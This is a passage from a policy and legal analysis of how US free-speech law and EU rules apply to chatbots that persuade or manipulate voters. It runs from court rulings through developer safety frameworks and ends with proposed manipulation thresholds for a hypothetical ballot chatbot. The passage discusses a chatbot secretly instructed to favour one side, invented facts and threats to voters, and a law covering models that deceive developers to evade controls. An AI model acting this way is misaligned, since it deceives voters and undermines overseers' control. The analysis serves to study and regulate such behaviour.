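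The person reading a language model's answer has the best-established First Amendment claim. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the addressees' right to receive the material, not on any right of the foreign senders. Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade association of large online companies, made the same point at a panel in Congress, saying that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he has no First Amendment rights himself (transcribed in NetCaucus, 2026).

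Users also speak through chatbots. If a tenant uses a chatbot to draft a letter to a newspaper about rents, a state that restricts the chatbot also restricts the letter. Barthold compares such a restriction to a tax on a newspaper's ink and paper.

Barthold deliberately puts developers last on his list. They choose the training data, whether the model has a sense of humour, and how firmly it disagrees with a user who seems to be wrong. Barthold regards these choices as expressive. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), who was on the same panel, agreed that some of what developers do is expressive but thought that much of it is not.

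The ballot chatbot that secretly favours the No side shows why the difference matters. If the operator's expression is what counts, the hidden instruction has a strong claim to protection, because a person wrote it to promote an opinion. A slant that arose by accident during training has a weaker claim, because nobody chose it. It is slightly perverse that deliberate propaganda would get more protection than an accident. If the voter's right to receive information is what counts, a rule that reveals the instruction looks much more acceptable, because it gives the voter more information without taking any away.

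### What courts have decided about AI output

The Supreme Court came closest to the question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards, and that a state may not impose the balance of views it prefers. But the Court sent both cases back without a final decision on either law, because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

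In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell a language model to remove "hateful" posts and rely on it to determine which posts qualify. She left the question open.

A trial court faced a version of it a year later. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long use of its chatbots, including one modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of them proceed and was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The title of the law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* overstates the ruling. As its text explains, Conway declined to decide the point at that stage, and accepted that the company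 could assert its users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court will probably never review Conway's decision. According to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*, a state court in Georgia had instead suggested that chatbot output could be expressive. Neither ruling binds other courts.

Garcia's lawyers argued that output is not speech unless a person intended to communicate a message through it. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes one of their precedents, in which judges refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie, a talking cat, reasoning that a cat is not a person. The precedent is a good argument against rights for the chatbot itself, but it doesn't settle the claim of the listeners, because none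 of the people who had paid to hear Blackie were part of the case.

Civil-liberties groups emphasise what a government could do if chatbot output were unprotected. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in Garcia's case, warns that officials could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. An advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* imagines a state that lets chatbots recognise only two genders. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, concludes that treating the output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what a model may write. On the other side, Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that courts should hold the companies accountable for the harm their products cause.

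These positions conflict less than they seem to, because protected speech can still give rise to liability, for example for fraud or defamation. A court could therefore treat chatbot output as speech and still let a bereaved family sue. The next test may be a Florida suit in which a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, and in October the widow replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling for her would not show that a state may control what ChatGPT tells voters about rents, because American courts protect political argument more strongly than any other speech.

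One 2026 ruling helps those who want less protection. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, federal judge Edward Davila (2026) refused a request from TikTok, Meta and Google to block California's limits on personalised feeds for minors. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the decision for protecting a platform that blocks speech but not one that recommends it. In *Moody*, Kagan had left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected. Chatbots also adapt to their users, so a state might extend Davila's reasoning to them. That would be a stretch, though, because a chatbot composes its answers instead of ranking posts that other people wrote.

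### When a risk assessment becomes compelled speech

If chatbot answers are fully protected, a state that leaves them alone and requires only a report from the company could still violate the First Amendment. A report is also speech, and compelled speech, which the state forces a person or company to make, can violate the Amendment as much as a ban can. The two leading cases come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states.

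The closer of the two cases is NetChoice's challenge to California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law on children's privacy and safety online. Before offering a service that children were likely to use, a company had to write an assessment covering eight factors, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". It then had to draw up a plan, with a timetable, to reduce or eliminate the risks.

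California argued that the duty was about how companies handled data, and that the reports were confidential. Writing for a three-judge panel in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) rejected both arguments. The First Amendment can apply even when only the government reads the compelled statement. And a company cannot estimate how likely children are to see harmful material without first deciding which material is harmful. In California's own example, a pupil researches eating disorders for school and then gets more content about them. To assess that risk, the company must form an opinion on what kind of writing about eating disorders harms children.

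Smith applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies give opinions on controversial questions and because the duty to reduce the risks "deputizes" them as censors for the state. The duty probably failed that test because California could have encouraged voluntary filters, taught parents and children to use them, or enforced existing criminal laws.

Smith thought a duty to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" might be acceptable, but objected to this one because the risk was that children would see disfavoured speech. Smith contrasted it with a California privacy rule that requires large data businesses to report how many people ask them to delete or correct personal information. The panel left open whether the state could require an assessment limited to features that keep children using a product for longer.

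Smith (2026), in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, confirmed in March that the assessment duty "remains enjoined", although the panel lifted the injunction on much of the rest of the Act. Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective* lists the duty among the provisions not in effect.

The Ninth Circuit decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) less than three weeks after the first of these rulings. The case concerned a California law, AB 587, that made large social media companies report twice a year whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to disclose how many posts they had flagged in each category and what they had done about them. Omitting something material could cost a company up to $15,000 per violation per day.

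The state called the law a transparency measure, but the judges objected to what companies had to disclose. Whether a company treats posts about election fraud as misinformation is a political opinion, and the state cannot normally make anyone disclose one. The law did not require companies to have a policy on any of the categories, but the objection still applied because a company without one had to report that it had none. The judges suggested narrower alternatives, such as requiring a sample of removed posts with no explanation, but did not guarantee that these would be lawful.

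They did not rule on the parts of AB 587 that named no categories, such as the duty to explain how users' complaints are handled. Courthouse News' *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case* (2025) reports that California conceded that the law violated the First Amendment. The final judgment of March 2025 permanently bars the state from enforcing the requirement to file category reports, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *X'ed Out*.

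### The looser standard for plain facts

The law often requires companies to disclose information, such as calorie counts and interest rates. The main precedent for such rules is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to include that information. Under *Zauderer*, the government may compel a commercial disclosure if it is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a legitimate purpose such as preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome.

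The trial judge in the *X Corp.* case had applied this standard, reasoning that a company would only be stating its existing policies. AEI, a conservative think tank, called this misguided in a commentary because *Zauderer* was about deception over fees in lawyers' advertisements. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply the standard because the reports were not advertisements and a company had no economic motive to write them.

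Two newer disputes concern the line between fact and opinion. In one, Elon Musk's xAI sued over California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's complaint that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". But according to LawAI, Bernal also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could eventually win. The company has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

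The other dispute is over two California climate laws. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse-gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to describe their climate-related financial risks. According to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit's January 9, 2026 Hearing on SB 261*, the trial court treated the emissions figures as a *Zauderer* disclosure and applied intermediate scrutiny to the risk reports. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 pending the appeal but let SB 253 go ahead. The result of a persuasion experiment resembles an emissions figure, but what a company would write about its chatbot's effect on democracy is closer to a climate-risk report. The final decision on SB 261 could therefore matter a great deal to anyone drafting a requirement to assess AI.

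### Three ways to word a duty to assess persuasion

Suppose the state that is holding the rent referendum wants to know how strongly chatbots influence its voters. Its lawyers draft three versions of a duty for the companies:

- Report the results of any test you have run of how far your model changes users' opinions.
- Assess the risk that your model will give users misleading political content.
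- Reduce that risk.

The duty to report would probably survive, though narrowly. It covers figures the company already has, and the company can comply without saying which opinions are good. It must report a four-point shift whether the shift is towards Yes or No. This looks like the kind of measurement that Smith thought might be acceptable. The main danger is that a court would not see the report as commercial speech, in which case *Zauderer* would not apply and the state would need a better justification than general curiosity.

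Small changes to the reporting requirement could also make it unconstitutional. If the state required companies to report "manipulation" without defining the word, they would have to judge their own products in the state's terms. If the state chose only test topics that involve claims popular with one party, the topics would begin to resemble the categories in AB 587. Requiring new experiments would raise companies' costs and give them stronger grounds to argue undue burden, but requiring only existing results would give them a reason not to run experiments.

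The duty to assess misleading political content would probably fail. It has almost the same problem as the design code, because a company cannot estimate how often its chatbot misleads voters until it has decided whether "rent caps shrink the housing supply" is misleading. Keeping the assessment confidential would not help much. California lost even though it was trying to protect children, and a state would have a much weaker case for protecting adults from bad political arguments. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, which refers to "civic discourse", would face the same objection in an American court.

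The duty to reduce the risk is the weakest of the three, since it makes the company act on an opinion that the state has forced it to form. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that a federal judge blocked a related duty, which barred platforms from using designs or algorithms that they knew to be harmful, because it prohibited too much protected speech. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Judge John Mendez struck down a California law that made platforms remove political deepfakes near elections. Mendez had earlier blocked, on First Amendment grounds, most of a companion law against deceptive election content.

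A state could try to prohibit manipulative techniques instead, whatever the message. The design code similarly banned companies from using "dark patterns", interfaces that undermine a user's ability to choose, to lead children into things the companies had reason to know would harm the children's well-being. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit kept this ban on hold because it did not define the prohibited conduct clearly enough. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* correctly points out that the judges objected to vague terms and did not find that the ban burdened companies' speech, so California could rewrite it. But a clear ban would be harder to write for political persuasion, because people agree less about what counts as harm.

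A requirement to disclose the ballot chatbot's hidden instruction is more likely to be upheld. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court let corporations spend money on election advocacy but upheld rules requiring sponsors to identify themselves in their advertisements. A notice that the operator has told the chatbot to favour No is similarly factual. The operator would reply that the notice forces it to reveal a political opinion, which the Ninth Circuit would not allow in *X Corp.* The state should probably win, since it would be asking about an instruction inside a product rather than the company's views, but no court has decided such a case.

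### The frontier-AI laws leave persuasion out

California and New York have passed laws that require the developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage risk, but neither law covers political persuasion.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is about "catastrophic risk", and its definition of that term would not cover a chatbot that changed a million votes. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also arise from the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

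Two of the law's provisions concern deception. Its list of crimes includes theft by false pretences, so a model that acted on its own to swindle people out of more than $1 billion could be covered. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither provision covers a model's effect on users' political beliefs.

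New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach, focusing on mass casualties and enormous financial damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. A developer may choose to test for persuasion and publish the results, but these laws don't require it. The narrow definitions also make the laws easier to defend in court, because whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent is a technical question that doesn't depend on politics.

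### Demanding neutrality

A government can also control speech by requiring it to be neutral. Texas said that its social media law protected users from viewpoint discrimination, but in her *Moody* opinion, Kagan treated this as an attempt to change what private companies express. A law requiring every chatbot to be politically neutral would face the same objection.

The federal government has used its purchasing power instead. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The second principle requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's list of objectionable concepts includes critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic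 racism, but the order names no dogma of the right. A vendor could follow the text quite closely by training its model to avoid only the listed ideas, but the model would not be neutral.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance requiring agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models. Agencies must also collect documents such as acceptable-use policies and model cards, which are developers' summaries of how a model works and performs, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The order lets vendors comply partly by disclosing information such as a system prompt, and it doesn't require them to hand over the model itself. On its own, a duty to disclose the prompt would be content-neutral.

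The order is easier to defend than a general law because it covers only what the government buys. An agency may choose a particular kind of model for its own staff, just as it may choose its own textbooks. But the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) that the government may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. A company that keeps a separate version for federal agencies has little ground to object. If it has only one model, or finds a second too expensive to maintain, the terms of a federal contract will also affect the answers its other users get. The order does not cover those users, so a court might well treat this effect as the result of the company's own business decision.

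### Pressure without a law

Officials can also pressure companies without passing a law. The Supreme Court first addressed this in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), after a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of "objectionable" books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban books, but the Court found that it had set up a system of informal censorship.

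In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously reaffirmed that officials may criticise an opinion as sharply as they like and try to persuade others to reject it, but may not coerce a private intermediary into punishing or suppressing it. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had pushed insurers to stop doing business with it and had offered one of them leniency over unrelated violations. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, judges consider the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the message mentioned adverse consequences, and whether the recipient understood it as a threat.

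Under this rule, an agency may publish a study showing that a chatbot moves voters towards a No vote, and its director may call the chatbot a disgrace. But the director may not tell the company that its tax audit will go better if the next version gives different answers. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, came closer to that kind of pressure in July 2025, when he wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta alleging that their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records and raised possible violations of the state's consumer-protection law. Such a ranking is an opinion, and Bailey had the power to sue the companies over it.

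However, the rule is hard to enforce because a company that receives such a letter may have several other reasons to retrain its model. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), states and social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals. Unlike those plaintiffs, who knew which posts had been removed, a chatbot's users may never notice that its answers have changed.

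## Defining the harm and setting a threshold

Husovec's reading of European law and the Ninth Circuit's rulings on California's laws both suggest that chatbot assessments should not make officials or companies decide which lawful opinions are harmful. The definition of harm has to follow this advice because every later test and safeguard depends on it. The definition can refer to how a chatbot influences voters, or to what happens to them as a result, but not to the opinions they end up with.

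### Process and outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by its process. They draw on the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who distinguishes influence that bypasses reason from influence that counters it. Influence bypasses reason when it works outside a person's awareness, as the ballot chatbot's might if it quietly put the No case first in every answer. It counters reason when it stirs up feelings that the person notices but that override their judgement, as the chatbot's would if it shamed tenants for being selfish.

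El-Sayed and colleagues give several reasons for focusing on process. Most people agree that manipulation is wrong, but they often disagree about which outcomes are bad. For example, a chatbot that persuades people to count calories may help one user and harm another who is underweight. Outcomes also have many causes, whereas a developer can change how its model argues. And manipulated people tend to make worse choices, so reducing manipulation should prevent some bad outcomes.

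However, applying a process definition can still depend on the assessor's political views. El-Sayed and colleagues list some techniques that an assessor could recognise without any view on rents, such as threats and false claims of expertise, but they also list fearmongering, scapegoating and cherry-picking. One assessor might call "Landlords are to blame for high rents" scapegoating, while another might call it basic economics. Their definition of rational persuasion has the same problem, because it requires "sound reasons" or "trustworthy evidence", and each side of the rent debate thinks that the other has neither. An assessor should therefore check only for techniques that people on both sides would recognise.

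Article 5 of the AI Act adds a condition about the outcome. It prohibits an AI system only if all of these are true:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

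*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes Article 5 as defining manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes. That is only partly right because the first two conditions concern process, although the last determines whether the ban applies. The table compares a definition based only on process, one based only on harm, and Article 5 across four things the ballot chatbot might do.

| What the chatbot does | Process only | Harm only | Article 5 |
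|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a clause in the measure, and voters who believe it switch to No | Catches it | Catches it if a No vote counts as harm | Catches it if a No vote counts as significant harm |
| Threatens to tell a voter's landlord how they voted, but the voter ignores it | Catches it | Misses it | Probably misses it |
| Explains the measure accurately, and a tenant votes No and later loses their home | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
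| Gives a million voters true and relevant arguments for No, and hides who is paying | Mostly misses it | Catches it if a No vote counts as harm | Probably misses it |

The harm condition works well enough for fraud, because nearly everyone agrees that losing one's savings is bad, but it works badly for votes. To show that the invented clause caused significant harm, an official might have to argue that voting No was harmful, which is what the vote is meant to settle. The official could instead argue that the clause made the vote less fair, but that comes close to a process definition.

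Harm is also difficult to test for before release. Researchers cannot ethically cause participants significant harm, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measures smaller changes in beliefs and behaviour as a proxy. It argues that testing before release should also cover process, because testers can observe what a model does before anyone knows how it will affect the public. Testers still need to measure both process and effects, since the paper found that how often a model manipulates does not consistently predict how well it persuades.

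The hidden sponsor is the hardest case, because every argument in the campaign could be true, relevant and clearly explained. El-Sayed and colleagues count misrepresenting one's identity as deception, so they would object if the chatbot claimed to be independent, but probably not if it never mentioned the sponsor. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* comes closer to covering this case, because it says rational persuasion relies on "transparent goals". A campaign with a hidden sponsor would not meet that description, but it would not clearly be manipulation either, since voters can still reason about what they read.

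Voters cannot allow for a source they don't know about. A voter who knew that a landlords' association was paying for a chatbot's answers would look for the arguments that were missing. People have long published political arguments anonymously, often for good reasons, but someone reading an unsigned leaflet can see that it takes a side. A voter who asks a general-purpose chatbot for help usually has no reason to suspect that it does. Assessors should probably treat concealment as a separate harm, so that they can object to the hidden sponsor without pretending that the arguments are bad.

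### The Code of Practice, clause by clause

The EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, contains a definition that developers already have to work with. Providers of general-purpose AI models can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that this would mean about 5 to 15 providers. "Systemic risk" here means large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of such models, a narrower meaning than in the Digital Services Act.

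Every provider that signs the chapter must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and "harmful manipulation". The chapter defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs".

"Strategic" implies that someone has a plan. The word covers the operator of the ballot chatbot, but probably not a slant that arose by accident in training or a gradual, unintended loss of independent reasoning.

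"Distortion" is the weakest word in the definition because it implies an undistorted belief, which the Code doesn't describe. A belief could be distorted because somebody impaired the person's reasoning, or just because it is false. Article 5 avoids this ambiguity by linking distortion to a person's ability to make an informed decision. The Code leaves that link out, so an official who supports the rent cap could claim that anyone who expects it to cause a housing shortage has a distorted belief.

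The distortion must come from targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". This condition is neutral because it depends on who receives a message, not its content. It would cover a campaign aimed at millions of voters and a chatbot advising the minister who drafts the rent cap. But the Code gives no numbers, so it is unclear whether a town with 8,000 voters is a large population. The clause also excludes a chatbot that persuades one lonely user to hand over their savings.

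The definition then lists the means as "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". The chapter's glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs, but it has no entry for persuasion, which normally includes fair argument. A campaign that won over millions of people with excellent evidence would therefore meet every part of the definition except "distortion".

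Personalised targeting is also a doubtful item, because El-Sayed and colleagues find little inherent harm in personalisation. Telling a tenant how the cap would affect tenants is useful. The danger comes from combining personalisation with manipulation, for example by sending frightening messages to people prone to anxiety.

The most useful clause refers to influence that people "are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect". Two assessors who disagree about rents could agree on whether voters had any way of knowing about the hidden instruction. But the Code introduces this clause with "particularly", so undetectable influence is a more serious case, not a requirement. The Code also doesn't specify what people must be unaware of. The ballot chatbot's users know that they are talking to an AI system, but they don't know that it was instructed to favor one side.

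An appendix to the chapter adds to the problem by requiring signatories to look for risks beyond the four. Its examples include risks from "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". Read literally, "false content" could make a mistaken rent forecast a systemic risk, even if nobody used a deceptive technique.

A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The appendix also lists risks to freedom of expression and information, which a provider would create by suppressing false content too eagerly. The Code doesn't rank the two risks. A provider could largely avoid the conflict by treating false statements as possible evidence of deception rather than as a risk in themselves.

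### Deciding in advance how much is too much

Even a precise definition doesn't settle how much manipulation is acceptable. The Code requires providers to decide this in writing before they release a model. For each of the four risks, including manipulation, they must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must then explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable.

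It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model, the model can improve after testing, and users can get around safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

Setting the threshold before seeing the results also helps keep it neutral. Otherwise, a company could choose a threshold that its model passes, and an official who knows that a chatbot moves voters towards No could choose one that the chatbot fails.

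METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has shown how difficult it is to set a threshold for persuasion. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample document for companies that want to follow the Code. For cyberattacks, the August 2025 version suggests a tier that a model reaches when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For weapons, a model reaches the tier when it can give expert-level guidance that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. For manipulation, METR quotes the Code's definition, notes that somebody should define a measurable tier, and leaves the space blank.

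Several differences between weapons and persuasion explain the gap:

- **Agreement about the harm.** Almost nobody wants a stranger to be able to make nerve gas. Changing people's votes, on the other hand, is the purpose of an election campaign.
- **A natural place for the line.** It matters a great deal whether a novice can or cannot make a weapon. Persuasion increases gradually, and nothing special happens between a shift of four points and a shift of five.
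- **Legitimate uses.** Biological knowledge has good uses too, but a developer can block instructions for making a pathogen and leave most of biology alone. The skills that make a model persuasive, such as explaining clearly and answering objections, are the same ones that make it a good tutor.
- **Context.** A recipe for a poison works in any country. The effect of an argument depends on the audience, the subject and what people have already heard.

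METR follows its blank tier with some sample safeguards. One is that social media platforms might limit uses of a model that would "asymmetrically benefit certain political groups". This shows how easily a safeguard can come to depend on viewpoint, because almost any effective campaign benefits one group more than another. To apply this one, a platform would have to work out who gains from each message, and a chatbot that explained the rent cap honestly could fail because the explanation helped one side.

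### What the developers have done

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for tracking severe risks, listed persuasion as one of four categories and set thresholds for it on a scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm is "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says that persuasion does not meet these criteria and that many of the problems it poses need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The company still bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and still investigates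 influence operations.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, criticized the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered persuasion one of the best features of the original framework, and he objected that OpenAI had not even kept it as a "research category", the label for risks that need more study before OpenAI can track them. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as an issue for society and regulators.

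OpenAI is probably right that deaths and dollars are poor measures of the harm that persuasion does, but persuasion can still do harm that these measures miss. A chatbot that secretly decided a referendum might kill nobody and cost nothing, but most people would still consider it a serious matter.

OpenAI has since returned to the subject because of the EU's Code. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with the Code and with California's SB 53. The document defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. This definition is narrower than the Code's in one useful respect, because it leaves out beliefs. Yet its examples include "manipulate public opinion", and the document doesn't explain how that differs from persuading the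 public.

The framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before it. That is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on what users do with a model, but less so for a referendum on a fixed date, since the company might discover the problem only after the vote. The lack of a tier is also hard to reconcile with the Code, although the document is only a public summary and the full framework may contain one.

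Google DeepMind announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. DeepMind's stated reason is that people increasingly use AI in everyday life, so the company needs to know that nobody can misuse AI to manipulate them.

Under the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if its manipulative capabilities allow it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this is reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

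Google DeepMind and OpenAI seem to agree more than their decisions suggest. Google DeepMind accepts that manipulation does harm more slowly than some other risks and that society can defend itself. It concludes that strict and costly security for models that pose this risk is not worthwhile, but it keeps the threshold. OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy would probably exclude manipulation for much the same reasons.

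Keeping the threshold seems better, because it gives the company a reason to test. But Google DeepMind's framework doesn't define how large a "substantial" change is or which contexts are "high stakes", so outsiders can't tell whether a model has reached the threshold. The reference to severe harm also raises the same problem as Article 5, since somebody has to decide whether a changed vote is harmful.

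Anthropic's position is between the two. Its *Voluntary Commitments* lists the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. They cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development, but not persuasion. A separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, does assess harmful manipulation. Anthropic published it to comply with SB 53, but SB 53 does not cover political persuasion, so the EU's Code is the more likely reason for including manipulation. Anthropic's statement on signing the Code emphasised the risk from weapons.

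Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind sets a threshold for manipulation in its main safety policy. OpenAI and Anthropic address it in documents they wrote to comply with the law. This suggests the Code has some effect, even though it is voluntary and its definition is loose.

### A definition and a threshold for the ballot chatbot

Even with better wording, the Code would not help much with the ballot chatbot, because it applies to the company that developed the underlying model, while the hidden instruction may come from an operator who pays to use that model. A definition for the referendum should therefore apply to the chatbot as voters encounter it, with the operator's instructions in place. It could cover two harms.

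*Manipulation* means that the chatbot does any of the following when it answers a question about the measure, whichever side benefits:

- misstates the text of the measure, the rules of the vote or the contents of a source that it cites;
- claims to be a human being, an official or an independent adviser when it is not;
- threatens the voter, or invents facts about how other people are voting.

*Concealment* means that the operator has instructed the chatbot to favour one side and has not told voters.

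Neither definition mentions rents or requires proof that a voter was harmed. An operator can also tell in advance whether it is complying, as legality requires. The list is limited to criteria that supporters and opponents of the cap can apply in the same way. It therefore leaves out a good deal, including appeals to fear and one-sided selection of true facts, and will miss some real manipulation.

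The authority could then set three tiers before testing begins:

- **Acceptable.** Testers find manipulation in fewer than 1% of conversations about the measure, and there is no concealment. It does not matter how many votes the chatbot moves.
- **Needs correction.** Testers find manipulation in at least 1% of conversations, or there is concealment.
- **Unacceptable until corrected.** The chatbot needs correction, and the manipulation or concealed instruction could move at least 0.25% of all votes in either direction.

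The rate of manipulation is fairly easy to check. If testers find no manipulation in 300 representative conversations, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

To estimate the effect on the vote, the assessor multiplies the share of voters who consult the chatbot about the measure by the shift in voting intention among them. The assessor measures that shift by comparing the chatbot with an otherwise identical version that lacks the instruction or the manipulative behaviour. If 13% of voters consulted it, which is the AI Security Institute's figure for all political use of chatbots in Britain, a shift of 1.9 percentage points would reach the limit, because 0.13 × 1.9 is about 0.25. If only 1% consulted it, the shift would have to be 25 points. This calculation replaces the Code's vague "large populations" with a number.

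A shift of 1.9 points is hard to measure, however. When opinion is evenly divided, a simple experiment needs about 4,800 voters in each of two groups for a margin of error of two points. To leave a safety margin, the assessor should use the upper end of the estimate, so a small experiment could put a chatbot in the top tier even if its real effect is slight. The unfairness is limited because effect alone never puts a chatbot there. An operator can leave the tier by fixing the false statements or disclosing the instruction, and can then keep arguing for No.

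The figures of 1% and 0.25% are political choices, and no experiment can show that they are right. Someone who cares more about close referendums would choose lower ones. Neutrality depends on the authority applying the figures equally to both sides and setting them before it knows which side the chatbot favours.

Small changes to the wording would undo much of this. If "misstates the text of the measure" became "makes misleading claims about the measure", an official who supports the cap could count every prediction of a housing shortage as misleading. Adding "exploits voters' fears" would let the same official object to those predictions, and would also let an opponent of the cap object to warnings about eviction. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account, and a tenant's fear of eviction is relevant to a vote on the cap.

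A rule against persuading people "to vote against their interests" would be worse, because the assessor would have to know how tenants ought to vote. The threshold should also treat Yes and No alike. If the authority counted only shifts towards No, perhaps because the only known complaint concerned a No campaign, a chatbot that secretly favoured Yes could move as many votes without ever reaching the top tier.

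## Measuring how strongly a model persuades and how often it manipulates

To place the ballot chatbot in one of those tiers, an assessor needs to know how often it manipulates and how much it changes votes. Manipulative propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. An assessor can measure it by reading what the model writes. Persuasive efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after contact with a model, compared with a control group. Measuring efficacy requires an experiment on people, and small choices in its design can change the result substantially.

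### How a persuasion experiment works

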